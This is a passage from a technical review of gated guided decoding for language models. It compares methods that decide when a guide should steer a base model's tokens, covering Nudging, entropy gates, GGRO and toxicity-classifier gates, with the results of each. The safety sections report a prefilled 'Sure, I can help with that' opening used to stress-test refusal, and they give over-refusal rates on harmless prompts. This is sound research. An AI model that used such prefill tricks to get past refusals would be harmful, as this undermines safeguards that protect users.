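If an unacceptable response is nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention and guidance always works, the threshold is 10%. If guidance works only half the time, the threshold rises to about 18%. A less reliable guide should therefore intervene less often, even when the gate signal is the same and the two errors are just as bad.

A low error rate per token can still mean a high error rate per response, because false alarms add up over a response, just as the risk of a derailing token does. A gate that fires wrongly at 1% of tokens, independently at each step, would misfire at least once in about 95% of 300-token responses. Limiting this to 5% of acceptable responses would require a rate of about 0.017% per token, or one false alarm in nearly 6,000 tokens.

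In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, since neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text. If they came in runs of ten tokens, the same 1% rate would affect about 26% of responses. If the gate fired either throughout a response or not at all, it would affect only 1%. The per-token rate is therefore a poor guide to how many users receive an altered answer, and studies need to report both that rate and the share of responses altered.

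Repeated checks make missed interventions less likely. If a gate checks a bad response at five steps, and each check has an independent 60% chance of catching it, the gate misses it only 1% of the time. This helps only if guidance at the last of those steps can still rescue the response. A gate that catches nearly all bad responses could therefore still interfere with many good ones.

### One step ahead or several

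The gain formula assumes that the base model will write everything after the current token. In practice, the gate runs again at the next step, so standing aside now still allows guidance later, when it may be clearer whether the response needs it.

A rule that plans replaces V with W, the best expected payoff when later steps can also be guided at a cost of c each:

W(s) = max{ E_π[W(next)], (1/λ) · log E_π[exp(λ · W(next))] − c }

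The left-hand option is to stand aside, and the right-hand option is to guide. W is at least as large as V because the gate could always stand aside for the rest of the response.

In the state with a 5% chance of a bad token, with λ = 10 and c = 0.01, the one-step gain from guiding is 0.035, so a one-step rule applies guidance. Suppose, however, that guiding one token later could raise the payoff after a bad token from 0.1 to 0.65, after subtracting the cost of that guidance. The gain from guiding immediately then drops to about 0.008, which is less than c. It is better to wait and guide only in the 5% of cases where the bad token appears.

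Planning can also favour guiding when the one-step gain is zero. Suppose two equally likely tokens both have a value V of 0.5. The first leads to a step where the base model is equally likely to choose a continuation worth 0.9 or one worth 0.1, while the second leads to 0.5 whatever happens next. Guidance at the next step can favour the 0.9 continuation, so with the same strength and cost, W is 0.82 for the first token and 0.5 for the second. Guiding toward the first token now gains about 0.095.

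Planning matters even without a gate. Einbinder and colleagues give the optimum for whole responses, which multiplies the base probability of each finished response by exp(λ · score) and then rescales. If the score is 0 or 1, each next token's probability should therefore be multiplied by 1 + (e^λ − 1) · V, where V is the token's value. At λ = 10, this favours a token of value 0.9 over one of value 0.1 by a factor of 9, whereas the one-step formula favours it by a factor of almost 3,000. Guidance that continues through the response can be much gentler at each token because its effect is spread over many steps.

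Exact planning is infeasible because W depends on every possible continuation, but reinforcement learning can approximate it. *Timing is Everything* (2022) introduces LICRA, a method that learns both when to act and which action to take when every action carries a penalty. One version allows at most k actions, or a fixed total budget. With such a limit, guiding now means giving up the expected benefit of saving that action for later. That benefit should rise as the budget runs down and fall toward zero near the end of the response, because unused guidance is worthless once the response ends.

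### Chow's reject option

People were weighing a model's own answer against an alternative that takes more effort long before language models existed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern classifiers that can reject difficult inputs, usually so that a person or a slower procedure can handle them. His rule rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold T. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, then T = 1 − d. With d = 0.1, the system answers only when the most likely class has a probability of at least 90%.

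The same kind of rule works when the constraint is a budget. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that the best strategy is still to threshold the expected loss, but to accept inputs exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. This random acceptance would matter for a gate with a coarse signal, where many steps tie and a simple threshold would overshoot or undershoot the budget. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* adds that the uncertainty score only has to rank inputs correctly. Likewise, a gate signal only has to be higher where the gain is higher. It doesn't need to estimate the gain in the right units, because the threshold can be fitted on examples.

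Chow's rule carries over less well to next-token probabilities. *Nudging* (2024) uses its small aligned model when the probability of the base model's top token is below a threshold, which has the same form as Chow's rule. But Chow's rule uses the probability of being correct, and a token's probability doesn't measure how likely it is to lead to an acceptable response. The two synonyms would trigger this gate at any threshold above 0.5, although either would be acceptable. The base model could also assign 95% probability to a token that leads to a harmful answer.

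Even for ordinary classification, the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that when the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, no single threshold gives the best set of rejections. They proposed one threshold per class and tested it on optical and radar images of farmland with five kinds of land cover, where it improved accuracy at the same rejection rate for both classifiers they tried. The comparison favors their method, because they chose the thresholds on the test data and five thresholds can fit those data more closely than one. The theoretical result still holds and suggests that a gate might need different thresholds for, say, medical questions and small talk if its signal is biased differently on each.

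### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, however well the alternative performs, whereas learning to defer takes the alternative's accuracy into account. According to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), the first framework of this kind dates from 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that if all errors carry the same penalty, a classifier should defer to an expert when its top probability is no higher than the chance that the expert is right. If deferring carries the same penalty whatever the expert does, their loss reduces to that of the reject option.

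The rule can reverse a decision based on confidence alone. A classifier that is 60% sure should keep a case if the expert would be right only half the time. One that is 90% sure should defer to an expert who is right 99% of the time, if the penalty for using the expert is less than 0.09. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as α times the expert's error plus a fixed penalty β for using the expert. In guided decoding, the first term corresponds to the guide's mistakes and the second to its computation.

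Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, treat the case closest to guided decoding, in which the original model is fixed and only the rule for deferring can change. For any loss, the best rule is

defer when E[model's loss − expert's loss] ≥ c

If the guided distribution is the expert and the negative payoff is the loss, this rule is to guide when the gain is at least as large as the penalty for guiding. Soen and colleagues also develop a variant that gives more weight to the labels on which the expert does well, so it defers only when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. The choice between the two synonyms is ambiguous, but no guide could use that ambiguity.

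*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tests Nudging, whose gate looks only at the base model's top probability and ignores the guide's accuracy. The tests used nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and safety. Some pairs of guide and base model did much better than the unguided base model, and others did much worse. When a Qwen model guided another Qwen model, performance fell on every benchmark. Overlap between the guide's suggestions and the base model's likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work.

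Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens generally did worse, and the negative correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the guide is often wrong where the base model is uncertain, its bad token makes the following text harder to continue, and the base model's renewed uncertainty triggers more guidance. The loop is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it, because a weak base model would also be uncertain more often and wrong more often. The variation between guides with the same base model is stronger evidence that the rule should account for the guide's accuracy.

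Learning to defer usually treats each case separately, so passing one image to a radiologist does not change the next image. In decoding, every choice changes the next state. Classification also provides a correct label to learn from, while many tokens may be acceptable at the same decoding step. The comparison between model and expert still applies to decoding, but the guarantees proved for learning to defer do not automatically apply.

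### Advising on a budget

Work on artificial teachers deals with sequences directly. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained game-playing agent advise another agent that was still learning. The teacher could suggest an action only a fixed number of times. They compared four ways of spending this budget:

- Early advising gives advice at every step until the budget runs out.
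- Importance advising waits for states where the choice matters, measured by I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a). Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher expects after action a in state s.
- Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its action in advance, and gives advice only if that action differs from the teacher's.
- Predictive advising replaces the announcement with a classifier that guesses what the student will do.

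In Pac-Man, the teacher could give at most 1,000 pieces of advice over 1,000 training games, and one well-played game takes about 2,000 steps. When teacher and student used the same learning method and description of the game, importance advising beat early advising, and mistake correcting did better still. With the description that allowed higher scores, early advising was no better than no advice, so whether the same amount of advice helped depended on when the teacher gave it. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which gives the selective methods some advantage over early advising.

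The success of predictive advising depended on how accurate its guesses were. In Pac-Man, they were right about 80% to 86% of the time in most pairings, and the method sometimes matched mistake correcting. In Mountain Car, a simpler task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, accuracy was 44% to 59% and the method usually did no better than early advising. Torrey and Taylor note that wrong predictions cause both wasted advice and missed opportunities, which closely resemble unnecessary and missed interventions.

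Their importance measure, the difference between the best and worst values, needs changing before it can work for language. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and at almost any step some of them would ruin the response, so the difference is nearly always large. But a disastrous token with a probability of one in a million barely matters, and the gain formula gives it almost no weight because it weights by the base probabilities. The formula in effect combines importance with the chance of a mistake.

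Mistake correcting is also easier in decoding than in Torrey and Taylor's setting, because the base model's probabilities are available before it commits to a token. Judging whether the likely token is a mistake still requires the guide, so a gate that uses little compute is closer to predictive advising. *Interactive teaching strategies for agent training* offers a compromise in which student and teacher jointly initiate advice, to reduce the attention required of the teacher. A decoder could similarly use the base model's uncertainty to select steps for the guide to examine, then let the guide decide whether to act. Steps that the uncertainty signal did not select would remain unguided.

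Torrey and Taylor's student learns from advice, so the advice can improve its play in later games. The comparison is limited because guidance during decoding leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and helps only through the text it adds to the prefix.

Later work made the budget part of the teacher's decision problem. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) includes the remaining advice in the teacher's state, so the teacher can advise in a given situation when plenty is left and stay silent in the same situation when little is. Gan and colleagues tried a simple cap without this flexibility, rejecting all guidance once it exceeded 15% of tokens, and performance on difficult pairs got worse. They conclude that the quality of guidance matters more than its quantity. But the cap discarded guidance regardless of how much each step would have gained from it, so the result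 does not rule out a budget that saves guidance for the steps that need it most.

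## Gates that read the base model's uncertainty

A gate can use the base model's next-token distribution to select the steps that need guidance. The model computes this distribution at every step before any guide runs, so a gate that uses only it adds almost no computation. A top-probability gate applies the guide when the most likely token's probability is below a threshold, and an entropy gate applies it when the distribution's entropy is above a threshold.

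The two measures usually agree about which steps are uncertain, but entropy also counts the unlikely tokens. The table shows the distribution for the pill question and two others, all invented, with entropy computed using natural logarithms.

| Next-token distribution | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pill question: 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Two tokens at 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0.69 |
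| One token at 0.50 and fifty at 0.01 each | 0.50 | 2.65 |

A top-probability gate treats the last two rows identically, while an entropy gate with a threshold of 1.0 guides only the last one. *Nudging* recommends a top-probability threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, and Hu and colleagues found that an entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked best. Neither gate would guide the pill question, even though the base model will probably open with the wrong answer and guidance would gain 0.28 at λ = 10.

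### Uncertainty and disagreement

The case for these gates rests largely on a measurement in *Nudging*, which compared three pretrained models, Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B, with their aligned versions. Each aligned model answered 200 prompts from each of three test sets, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. At every position, the researchers checked how the pretrained model ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position alignment-related if the token ranked below third, which is also how Lin and colleagues defined a shifted position.

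The two models disagreed more often when the pretrained model's top probability was lower. When it was below 0.1, they disagreed more than 90% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the alignment-related positions while flagging only 11% of all positions.

The gate's usefulness depends on how common alignment-related positions are. Suppose they make up 7.8% of tokens, the share Lin and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B. In every 1,000 tokens, the gate would then flag about 62 of the 78 alignment-related positions, along with another 48 where the models roughly agree. It would miss 16 alignment-related positions, or about three in a 200-token answer.

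*Nudging* attributes the pattern to the pretrained model's lack of training on aligned responses, which leaves it uncertain at positions where an aligned model would write "Sure" or "However". This is plausible, but it doesn't obviously apply to a base model that already has alignment training, because that training should have made the model more confident at many of these positions. Later studies still use the same kind of gate on such models.

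### Nudging step by step

The Nudging method turns this measurement into a decoding procedure that requires no training, with a small aligned model guiding a large pretrained one.

1. The base model computes its next-token distribution. If the top probability is at or above the threshold, the decoder takes the most likely token and goes on to the next step.
2. If the top probability is below the threshold, the small aligned model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and drafts up to 16 tokens.
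3. If the draft finishes the answer, the decoder adds all of it and stops.
4. Otherwise, the decoder keeps only the draft's first word, and the base model continues from there.

The decoder inserts a whole word because the base model can turn a single token into a different word. On math problems, the Llama-2 guide mostly opened with "Sure". When the decoder inserted only that token, the base model would turn it into "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

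The main experiments covered 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Base model and guide | Base model alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Aligned version of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, guided by 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, guided by 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo-7B, guided by 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

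The large gain over Gemma-2-27B alone is a little misleading, because a pretrained model often fails to follow the instruction at all. The gain of 9.5 to 15.4 points over the guide alone is better evidence that the two models contribute different things. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and its guide scored 4.7%, but together they scored 86%.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the method was already less effective with Llama 3. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 68.5% when guided by an aligned 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 73.3% alone. *Nudging* attributes the weaker result to Llama 3's heavier post-training, which taught the small model mathematics as well as format.

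The researchers also tested averaging the two models' probabilities at every step, on a smaller sample of problems. Averaging scored 48.0% for Llama-2, 65.9% for Gemma-2 and 36.9% for OLMo, compared with 58.0%, 70.9% and 42.0% for Nudging. Averaging differs from Nudging both in where the guide acts and in how it changes the output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

For open-ended and safety-critical prompts, the researchers used thresholds of 0.4 for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and 0.5 for OLMo. GPT-4o rated the nudged answers about as safe as those of the aligned models, and much safer than those of the pretrained models. One likely reason is that a pretrained model's uncertainty is high at the start of an answer, so the guide writes the opening of a refusal. But the ratings cover whole answers, so they don't show whether the gate fired at the steps that determined safety.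 Open-ended answers can also be improved without a guide. A prompt with three worked examples scored slightly higher than Nudging on open-ended instructions for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, although it did much worse on the benchmarks.

The exact threshold mattered little, and results stayed strong between 0.2 and 0.5. The share of inserted tokens grew slowly as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and the guide usually supplied about 10% of the tokens. The main results use the thresholds that scored best, which makes them optimistic, but probably only slightly, because scores changed little with the threshold.

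Nudging Llama-2-70B with the 7B model ran at 87% of the large model's normal speed when both models kept their computations for earlier text in memory. In a version that calls the models through an API, the base model writes ahead and the decoder discards everything after the first uncertain token. Between 47.5% and 76% of the base model's output was discarded this way, but this version still ran 10.6 times as fast as averaging probabilities at every step because it made far fewer calls.

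An uncertainty gate can make an answer worse. Asked to praise the user in a sentence whose words all start with Y, Gemma-2-27B alone wrote "You are a young, youthful, and yippee person", which at least attempts the task. With Nudging, the model answered "You are a helpful assistant." The base model was uncertain because the request was unusual, and its small guide was no better at handling it.

### Gates compared at equal intervention rates

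Hu and colleagues tested whether using uncertainty to choose which steps to guide works better than other rules that guide equally often. They used the same two small models and the same harmful and ordinary prompts as in their always-on comparison. They varied each gate's threshold to cover a range of intervention rates.

- The random gate guides each step with a fixed probability.
- The positional gate guides only the first tokens of the response, because earlier studies found that safety training mainly changes the opening.
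- The entropy gates use either the current entropy or its ratio to the entropy one step earlier.
- The attention gates measure how far back the model's attention reaches, on the theory that a long reach marks the start of a new thought. They use only attention heads that normally concentrate on recent text.

Current entropy did best at nearly every intervention rate, for both models and both sets of prompts. The random gate did worse in every setting, so guiding fewer tokens was not enough by itself. The positional gate was competitive on harmful instructions at low rates, but its scores soon levelled off, and it did poorly on ordinary requests. The attention gates gave less consistent gains.

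The positions the entropy gate selected help explain this. They were mostly early in responses to harmful instructions and more evenly spread in responses to ordinary requests. Even on harmful instructions, guiding only the opening can miss harmful content that comes later. In one unguided response, Qwen3-1.7B first warned that hacking a company's database is a serious crime, then explained how someone with permission could do it.

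Two gates that intervene equally often can still differ in how much they influence the output. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, one with a value of 1 and the other 0. If they are equally likely, the variance of the value is 0.25. If one has a probability of 99%, the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, and the gain from weak guidance shrinks by the same factor. A random gate makes many of its interventions at confident steps, where guidance often changes almost nothing.

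The experiment therefore shows that entropy can be used to identify steps where guidance can change the text, though these may not be the steps where the text needs changing. Comparing the gates at equal KL divergence would be fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of guided tokens.

The advantage of entropy is also small in a related test on models that describe images. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to adjust the threshold of an activation-steering gate. With this gate, 29.0% of captions named absent objects, compared with 30.5% for a fixed threshold at the same intervention rate.

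### How many tokens to guide, and how strongly

Hu and colleagues then ran the entropy gate on the full HEx-PHI and AlpacaEval sets and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The base models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and some already had alignment training. In nearly every case, scores peaked when the gate guided between 20% and 80% of tokens. Guiding more tokens did not improve scores further and sometimes made responses worse.

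That is a very wide range, and a gate that fires at 80% of steps is hardly selective. The results at the lower end are more impressive. With 20% to 40% of tokens guided, pretrained Qwen3 models matched or beat their aligned versions on most of the benchmarks, while pretrained Llama models did so only on safety. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the Llama models' weaker writing, since their unguided answers repeated three-word sequences far more often than Qwen3's. When a smaller value model guided a larger base model, the best intervention rate was often even lower, which fits the rule that a less reliable guide should intervene less often.

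The best threshold was about 1.0 across model families, sizes and tasks, and varied much less than the best rate. Harmful prompts made the base model's distributions more spread out, so the same threshold guided more tokens on those prompts than on ordinary ones. A developer could therefore use one setting without first sorting the prompts.

High strengths probably worked better when the gate guided fewer tokens largely because of the scale of the scores. The rewards in these experiments range over tens of points, so λ = 1 is far stronger here than in the pill example. If the value model scored two candidates 5 points apart, guidance would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by e⁵, about 148, which is enough to reverse a 95% preference for the other. Errors in the scores of an always-on guide could override the base model's confident choices, while an entropy gate leaves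 most of those choices unchanged.

Strong guidance can also make the output more confident without making it better. As guidance strength rose from 0.5 to 4, average entropy kept falling, but reward scores often levelled off or dropped.

Best-of-N sampling, an alternative to guidance, generates N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When both methods used the same value model, guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8. Hu and colleagues estimate that guidance takes a quarter of the computation, 2 units instead of 8, but they seem to leave out the base model's work. Scoring ten candidates at a fifth of the steps requires two value-model passes per token on average, and the base model adds a third pass, so the saving would be a little under threefold.

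The gated guide can also be combined with best-of-N. At matched quality, this cut best-of-N's sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B and from 51.5 to 2.7 seconds for Llama-3.2-3B, but used about twice the memory.

Hu and colleagues mainly used a reward model to evaluate responses in these experiments. As a check, they also had GPT-4o score 100 responses per benchmark from 1 to 10, based on both harmlessness and helpfulness. The table shows the pretrained models' average scores from the reward model and GPT-4o.

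| Model and judge | HEx-PHI, no guide | HEx-PHI, every token | HEx-PHI, entropy gate | AlpacaEval, no guide | AlpacaEval, every token | AlpacaEval, entropy gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reward model | −10.27 | 12.86 | 12.66 | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-4o | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward model | 3.67 | 15.95 | 15.45 | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
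| Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | −23.34 | 1.34 | 0.95 | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

GPT-4o's scores confirm that guidance helps a lot on harmful instructions, so the gain is not just an artefact of the reward model. They give much weaker support to the claim that gating improves quality. On harmful instructions, the gated and always-on scores are nearly equal, and the gated score is slightly lower in five of the six comparisons. On ordinary requests, the gated responses scored higher for all three models, but only Qwen3-4B gained more than 0.2 points. The gate's main benefit on harmful instructions is therefore that it saves computation.

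### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used an entropy gate with a very different guide. Their method, minimal test-time intervention, applies classifier-free guidance only at high-entropy steps. For the second prediction, they append the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the existing text instead of removing the prompt, and compute the model's next-token distribution. They then steer away from that distribution, with γ set to 1.5. Appending the words lets them reuse the stored computations for the earlier text, so the second prediction takes little extra memory.

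They tested five models with greedy decoding on six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. The table gives average scores with an entropy threshold of 0.5 for every model.

| Model | No guidance | Every token | Entropy gate | Tokens guided by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.70 | 65.19 | 70.98 | 21.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 66.82 | 67.66 | 68.51 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.41 | 79.37 | 82.79 | 30.5% |
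| Qwen3-14B | 82.33 | 82.48 | 85.33 | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.67 | 86.02 | 89.55 | 31.2% |

Gating did better than both alternatives for every model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the always-on version put the error cue in a separate context while the gated version appended it to the current text. DeepSeek's gain was large because, without guidance, greedy decoding left it repeating itself on a set of difficult science questions. Its score on that set was 29.29% without guidance and 51.52% with it.

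In a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues compared the gate with its reverse. They ran Qwen3-8B eight times on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this time sampling its answers. Accuracy was 73.75% without guidance, 78.34% with guidance only where entropy was above 1.5, and 71.67% with guidance only where it was 1.5 or below. Only 1.9% of steps had entropy above 1.5.

The direction of this result supports entropy gating, but the competition has only 30 problems, so eight runs give 240 answers. The high-entropy gate got 11 more of them right than the unguided model, and the reversed gate got five fewer. Differences of that size can easily arise by chance. In the same experiments, Ling-mini-2.0's accuracy rose from 60% to 65% when the gate guided only 0.01% of tokens, and so little guidance probably did not produce the whole gain.

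When Yang and colleagues applied guidance to every token of Qwen3-8B's answers to coding problems, it rarely changed the top choice at low-entropy steps. Most changes occurred where entropy was high. This supports the idea that an entropy gate mostly finds steps where guidance can change the top choice. But it seems to conflict with the claim that guiding confident steps derails long answers. The result and the claim could both be true if harmful changes are rare at any one step but add up over thousands of steps.

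Guidance with error cues such as "OUTPUT ERROR" worked best, but cues such as "apple" and even "OUTPUT CORRECT" also did better than no guidance. Some of the gain therefore comes from disturbing the model at uncertain points, perhaps by breaking repetitive loops, rather than from steering it.

A gate also does not make every strong guide safe, because a guide that is too strong can ruin an answer even if it acts only at uncertain steps. Yang and colleagues replaced classifier-free guidance with a harsh form of contrastive decoding and tested it on Ling-mini-2.0. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 3.33% with guidance at every token and 1.67% with an entropy threshold of 0.5, where the gate guided 17.5% of tokens. It recovered to 66.67% only at a threshold of 2.0, where the gate guided 0.1% of tokens.

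With the milder classifier-free guidance, the gate saved a lot of time. Running Qwen3-14B on five benchmarks took 4,547 seconds without guidance, 12,411 seconds with guidance at every token, and 4,551 seconds with the gate at an entropy threshold of 1.0. Shorter answers partly offset the extra work.

### Reward gradients at uncertain steps

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* applies an entropy gate to safety. Its method, GGRO, intervenes when next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to 1.5 for safety and helpfulness and 2.0 for reasoning. The reward model only helps choose what to insert, not when to insert it.

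The decoder writes greedily until it reaches a high-entropy step, which completes a segment of text. It then uses the gradient of the reward to estimate how the reward would change if the segment started with a different token. The decoder inserts the most promising token there, and the base model rewrites the segment. After up to eight versions, the decoder keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

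The main safety test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has alignment training, and the harmful requests from HEx-PHI. The researchers supplied the misleading opening "Sure, I can help with that" to make refusal harder. A separate safety classifier judged 54.0% of the unguided responses harmful. GGRO reduced this to 26.2%, compared with 34.3% for best-of-64 and 43.1% for ARGS. With a 3-billion-parameter base model and a weaker reward model, GGRO lowered the rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

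Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement came from. When the decoder still chose among several versions of each segment but drew them from the base model without gradients, 38% of responses were harmful, so selection alone produced more than half of the reduction. When the researchers replaced entropy with top probability as the trigger, 32% of responses were harmful, compared with 26% for the full method. They take this as evidence that entropy is the better signal, but the gap could reflect a difference in how often the decoder intervened. In a separate test on 100 harmful prompts, raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 1.75 increased the share of harmful responses from 26% to 30%.

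### Confident harm and harmless indecision

All these gates assume that guidance helps at steps where the base model is uncertain. The position analysis in *Nudging* supports only the narrower claim that aligned and pretrained models tend to disagree at those steps. Many of those disagreements concern style, and the aligned model wrote every prefix, as in Lin and colleagues' study, so the analysis provides little evidence about responses that have started to go wrong.

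In open-ended writing, a model is often uncertain for harmless reasons, such as having to choose between good synonyms. Hu and colleagues' gate fired throughout responses to ordinary requests, and many of those responses would probably have been acceptable without it. Their average scores were higher, but many of the interventions could still have been unnecessary, because an unneeded change of wording may barely affect the score.

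GGRO, a gated method, refused 3.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One of the prompts it refused asked for Minnie Mouse's home address. The unguided model refused 6.0% of these harmless prompts, and best-of-64, which chooses among complete responses, refused 0.4%.

Harmful steps that the base model takes confidently are the more serious problem, because an uncertainty gate would never call the guide for them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects on the rest of the response, and that high-entropy positions are not always relevant to safety. On HEx-PHI, skipping the confident steps lost very little for the models and value model they tested. Always-on guidance scored at most 0.5 reward points higher than the gate, whereas guidance gained 12 to 25 points over no guidance.

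This doesn't show that the confident steps were harmless. The value model scores only the base model's ten most likely tokens, and it may be unable to change a choice that the base model makes with near certainty. A guide that replaces tokens outright, as in Nudging, has no such limit, so skipping confident steps could reduce its benefit more. The models also matter, because those in the HEx-PHI comparison had no alignment training, and a model deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests could do so with very low entropy.

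GGRO's test is the closest to this problem, because its misleading opening commits the model to helping before it writes anything. On the first 100 harmful prompts, lowering the entropy threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 reduced harmful responses from 38% to 26%. Lowering it further to 0.5 increased the inserted tokens from 9.7% to 16.2% of the text, but 25% of responses were still harmful. Either the entropy was below 0.5 when those responses turned harmful, so the gate didn't fire, or the gate fired and the guide failed to change the outcome. Recording the entropy at the token where each response turned harmful would help distinguish the two.

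## Gates that predict whether the response will turn out harmful

Some gates try to estimate directly whether a response is heading toward harm, because uncertainty doesn't show this. The older gates run a toxicity classifier on the text written so far. Value-filtered decoding, from 2026, estimates the chance that the finished response will be safe, with a limit on how many safe responses it alters.

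### Toxicity classifiers as triggers

Detoxification methods such as GeDi learn from whole texts labelled toxic or nontoxic, as if every word in a toxic text were toxic. They therefore also steer the model away from subjects and moods common in toxic text, such as anger. Kim and Cho (2023) describe a gate meant to prevent this, Gated Toxicity Avoidance (*GTA*). The base model picks a token, and a small classifier estimates the probability that the text with that token added is toxic. If the probability is above 0.005, the detoxification method chooses the token instead.

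The gate was tested on a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model, fine-tuned to write about 13 topics, with 1,000 texts per topic. DExperts, one of the three guides, favours tokens to which a model trained on nontoxic text gives a higher probability than a model trained on toxic text does. A classifier scored grammar out of 100.

| Method | Toxic texts | Texts on topic | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
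| GPT-2 alone | 1.85% | 71.7% | 84.6 | 7.89 |
| PPLM, every token | 0.58% | 65.9% | 43.9 | 30.04 |
| PPLM, gated | 0.62% | 72.7% | 85.3 | 8.73 |
| GeDi, every token | 0.03% | 68.2% | 85.0 | 7.89 |
| GeDi, gated | 0.03% | 71.1% | 84.2 | 7.90 |
| DExperts, every token | 0.05% | 62.9% | 41.5 | 43.90 |
| DExperts, gated | 0.05% | 71.0% | 84.3 | 7.91 |

PPLM and DExperts badly damaged the text when they guided every token, and the gate prevented nearly all of that damage without letting much more toxicity through. The averages slightly overstate the gate's benefit, because GPT-2 rarely wrote toxic text on these topics and the gate could leave almost all of it unguided. The perplexity scores also come from the model that wrote the text, so they penalise any departure from its usual output.

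Anger is a harder test because it is the most toxic topic. With a 762-million-parameter GPT-2, GeDi cut the share of texts that expressed anger from 53% to 16%, and adding the gate raised it back to 51%. Across all topics, human raters judged 76% of the larger model's texts to be on topic without guidance, 66% with GeDi and 76% with gated GeDi.

The gate also saved time. Generating 100 texts took 99 seconds without guidance, 960 with DExperts at every token and 210 with the gate. With a smaller version of DExperts, the gate cut the time from 297 seconds to 192. If the classifier took equally long in both tests, these times imply that the gate turned guidance on at only about 3% of tokens.

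The gate inherits any bias in its classifier. Xu and colleagues found that the data used to train earlier guides linked identity terms with toxicity. If the gate's classifier has learned the same link, the gate will apply guidance mostly to text about the groups those terms name. Kim and Cho did not measure this.

*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) presents UDDIA, which gates the correction of social bias. At each step, UDDIA measures how far the next-token distribution is from a distribution associated with each group, such as men and women. If the distances differ by more than a threshold, it adjusts a small set of GPT-2's parameters until the gap closes before picking the token. UDDIA raised perplexity from 11.35 to 12.66, while two methods that correct the output distribution directly raised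 it to more than 18. Those methods differ from UDDIA in more than the gate, so the gate may not explain all of the smaller increase.

For toxicity, Yang, Yi and colleagues tried a token-level gate but found it less effective than guiding every step, so they went back to guiding every step. To protect fluency, they checked the perplexity of the finished text and, if it was above a set limit, regenerated it with fewer layers adjusted. With a limit of 30, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 18.9%, and average perplexity fell from 25.45 to 22.64. A simpler explanation for the lower perplexity than the one they give is that the method discards disfluent drafts, since perplexity was much higher without the check. They suggest that steering away from toxicity may also make text more natural. The method took 0.70 seconds per token, compared with 0.03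 for GPT-2 alone.

Later work applies gated detoxification to the internal activations of newer models. *GAPS* (2026) builds on methods that steer only selected tokens, and adds gates that determine which dimensions of the activations to change. With the gates, perplexity was equal or lower at any given level of toxicity on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B.

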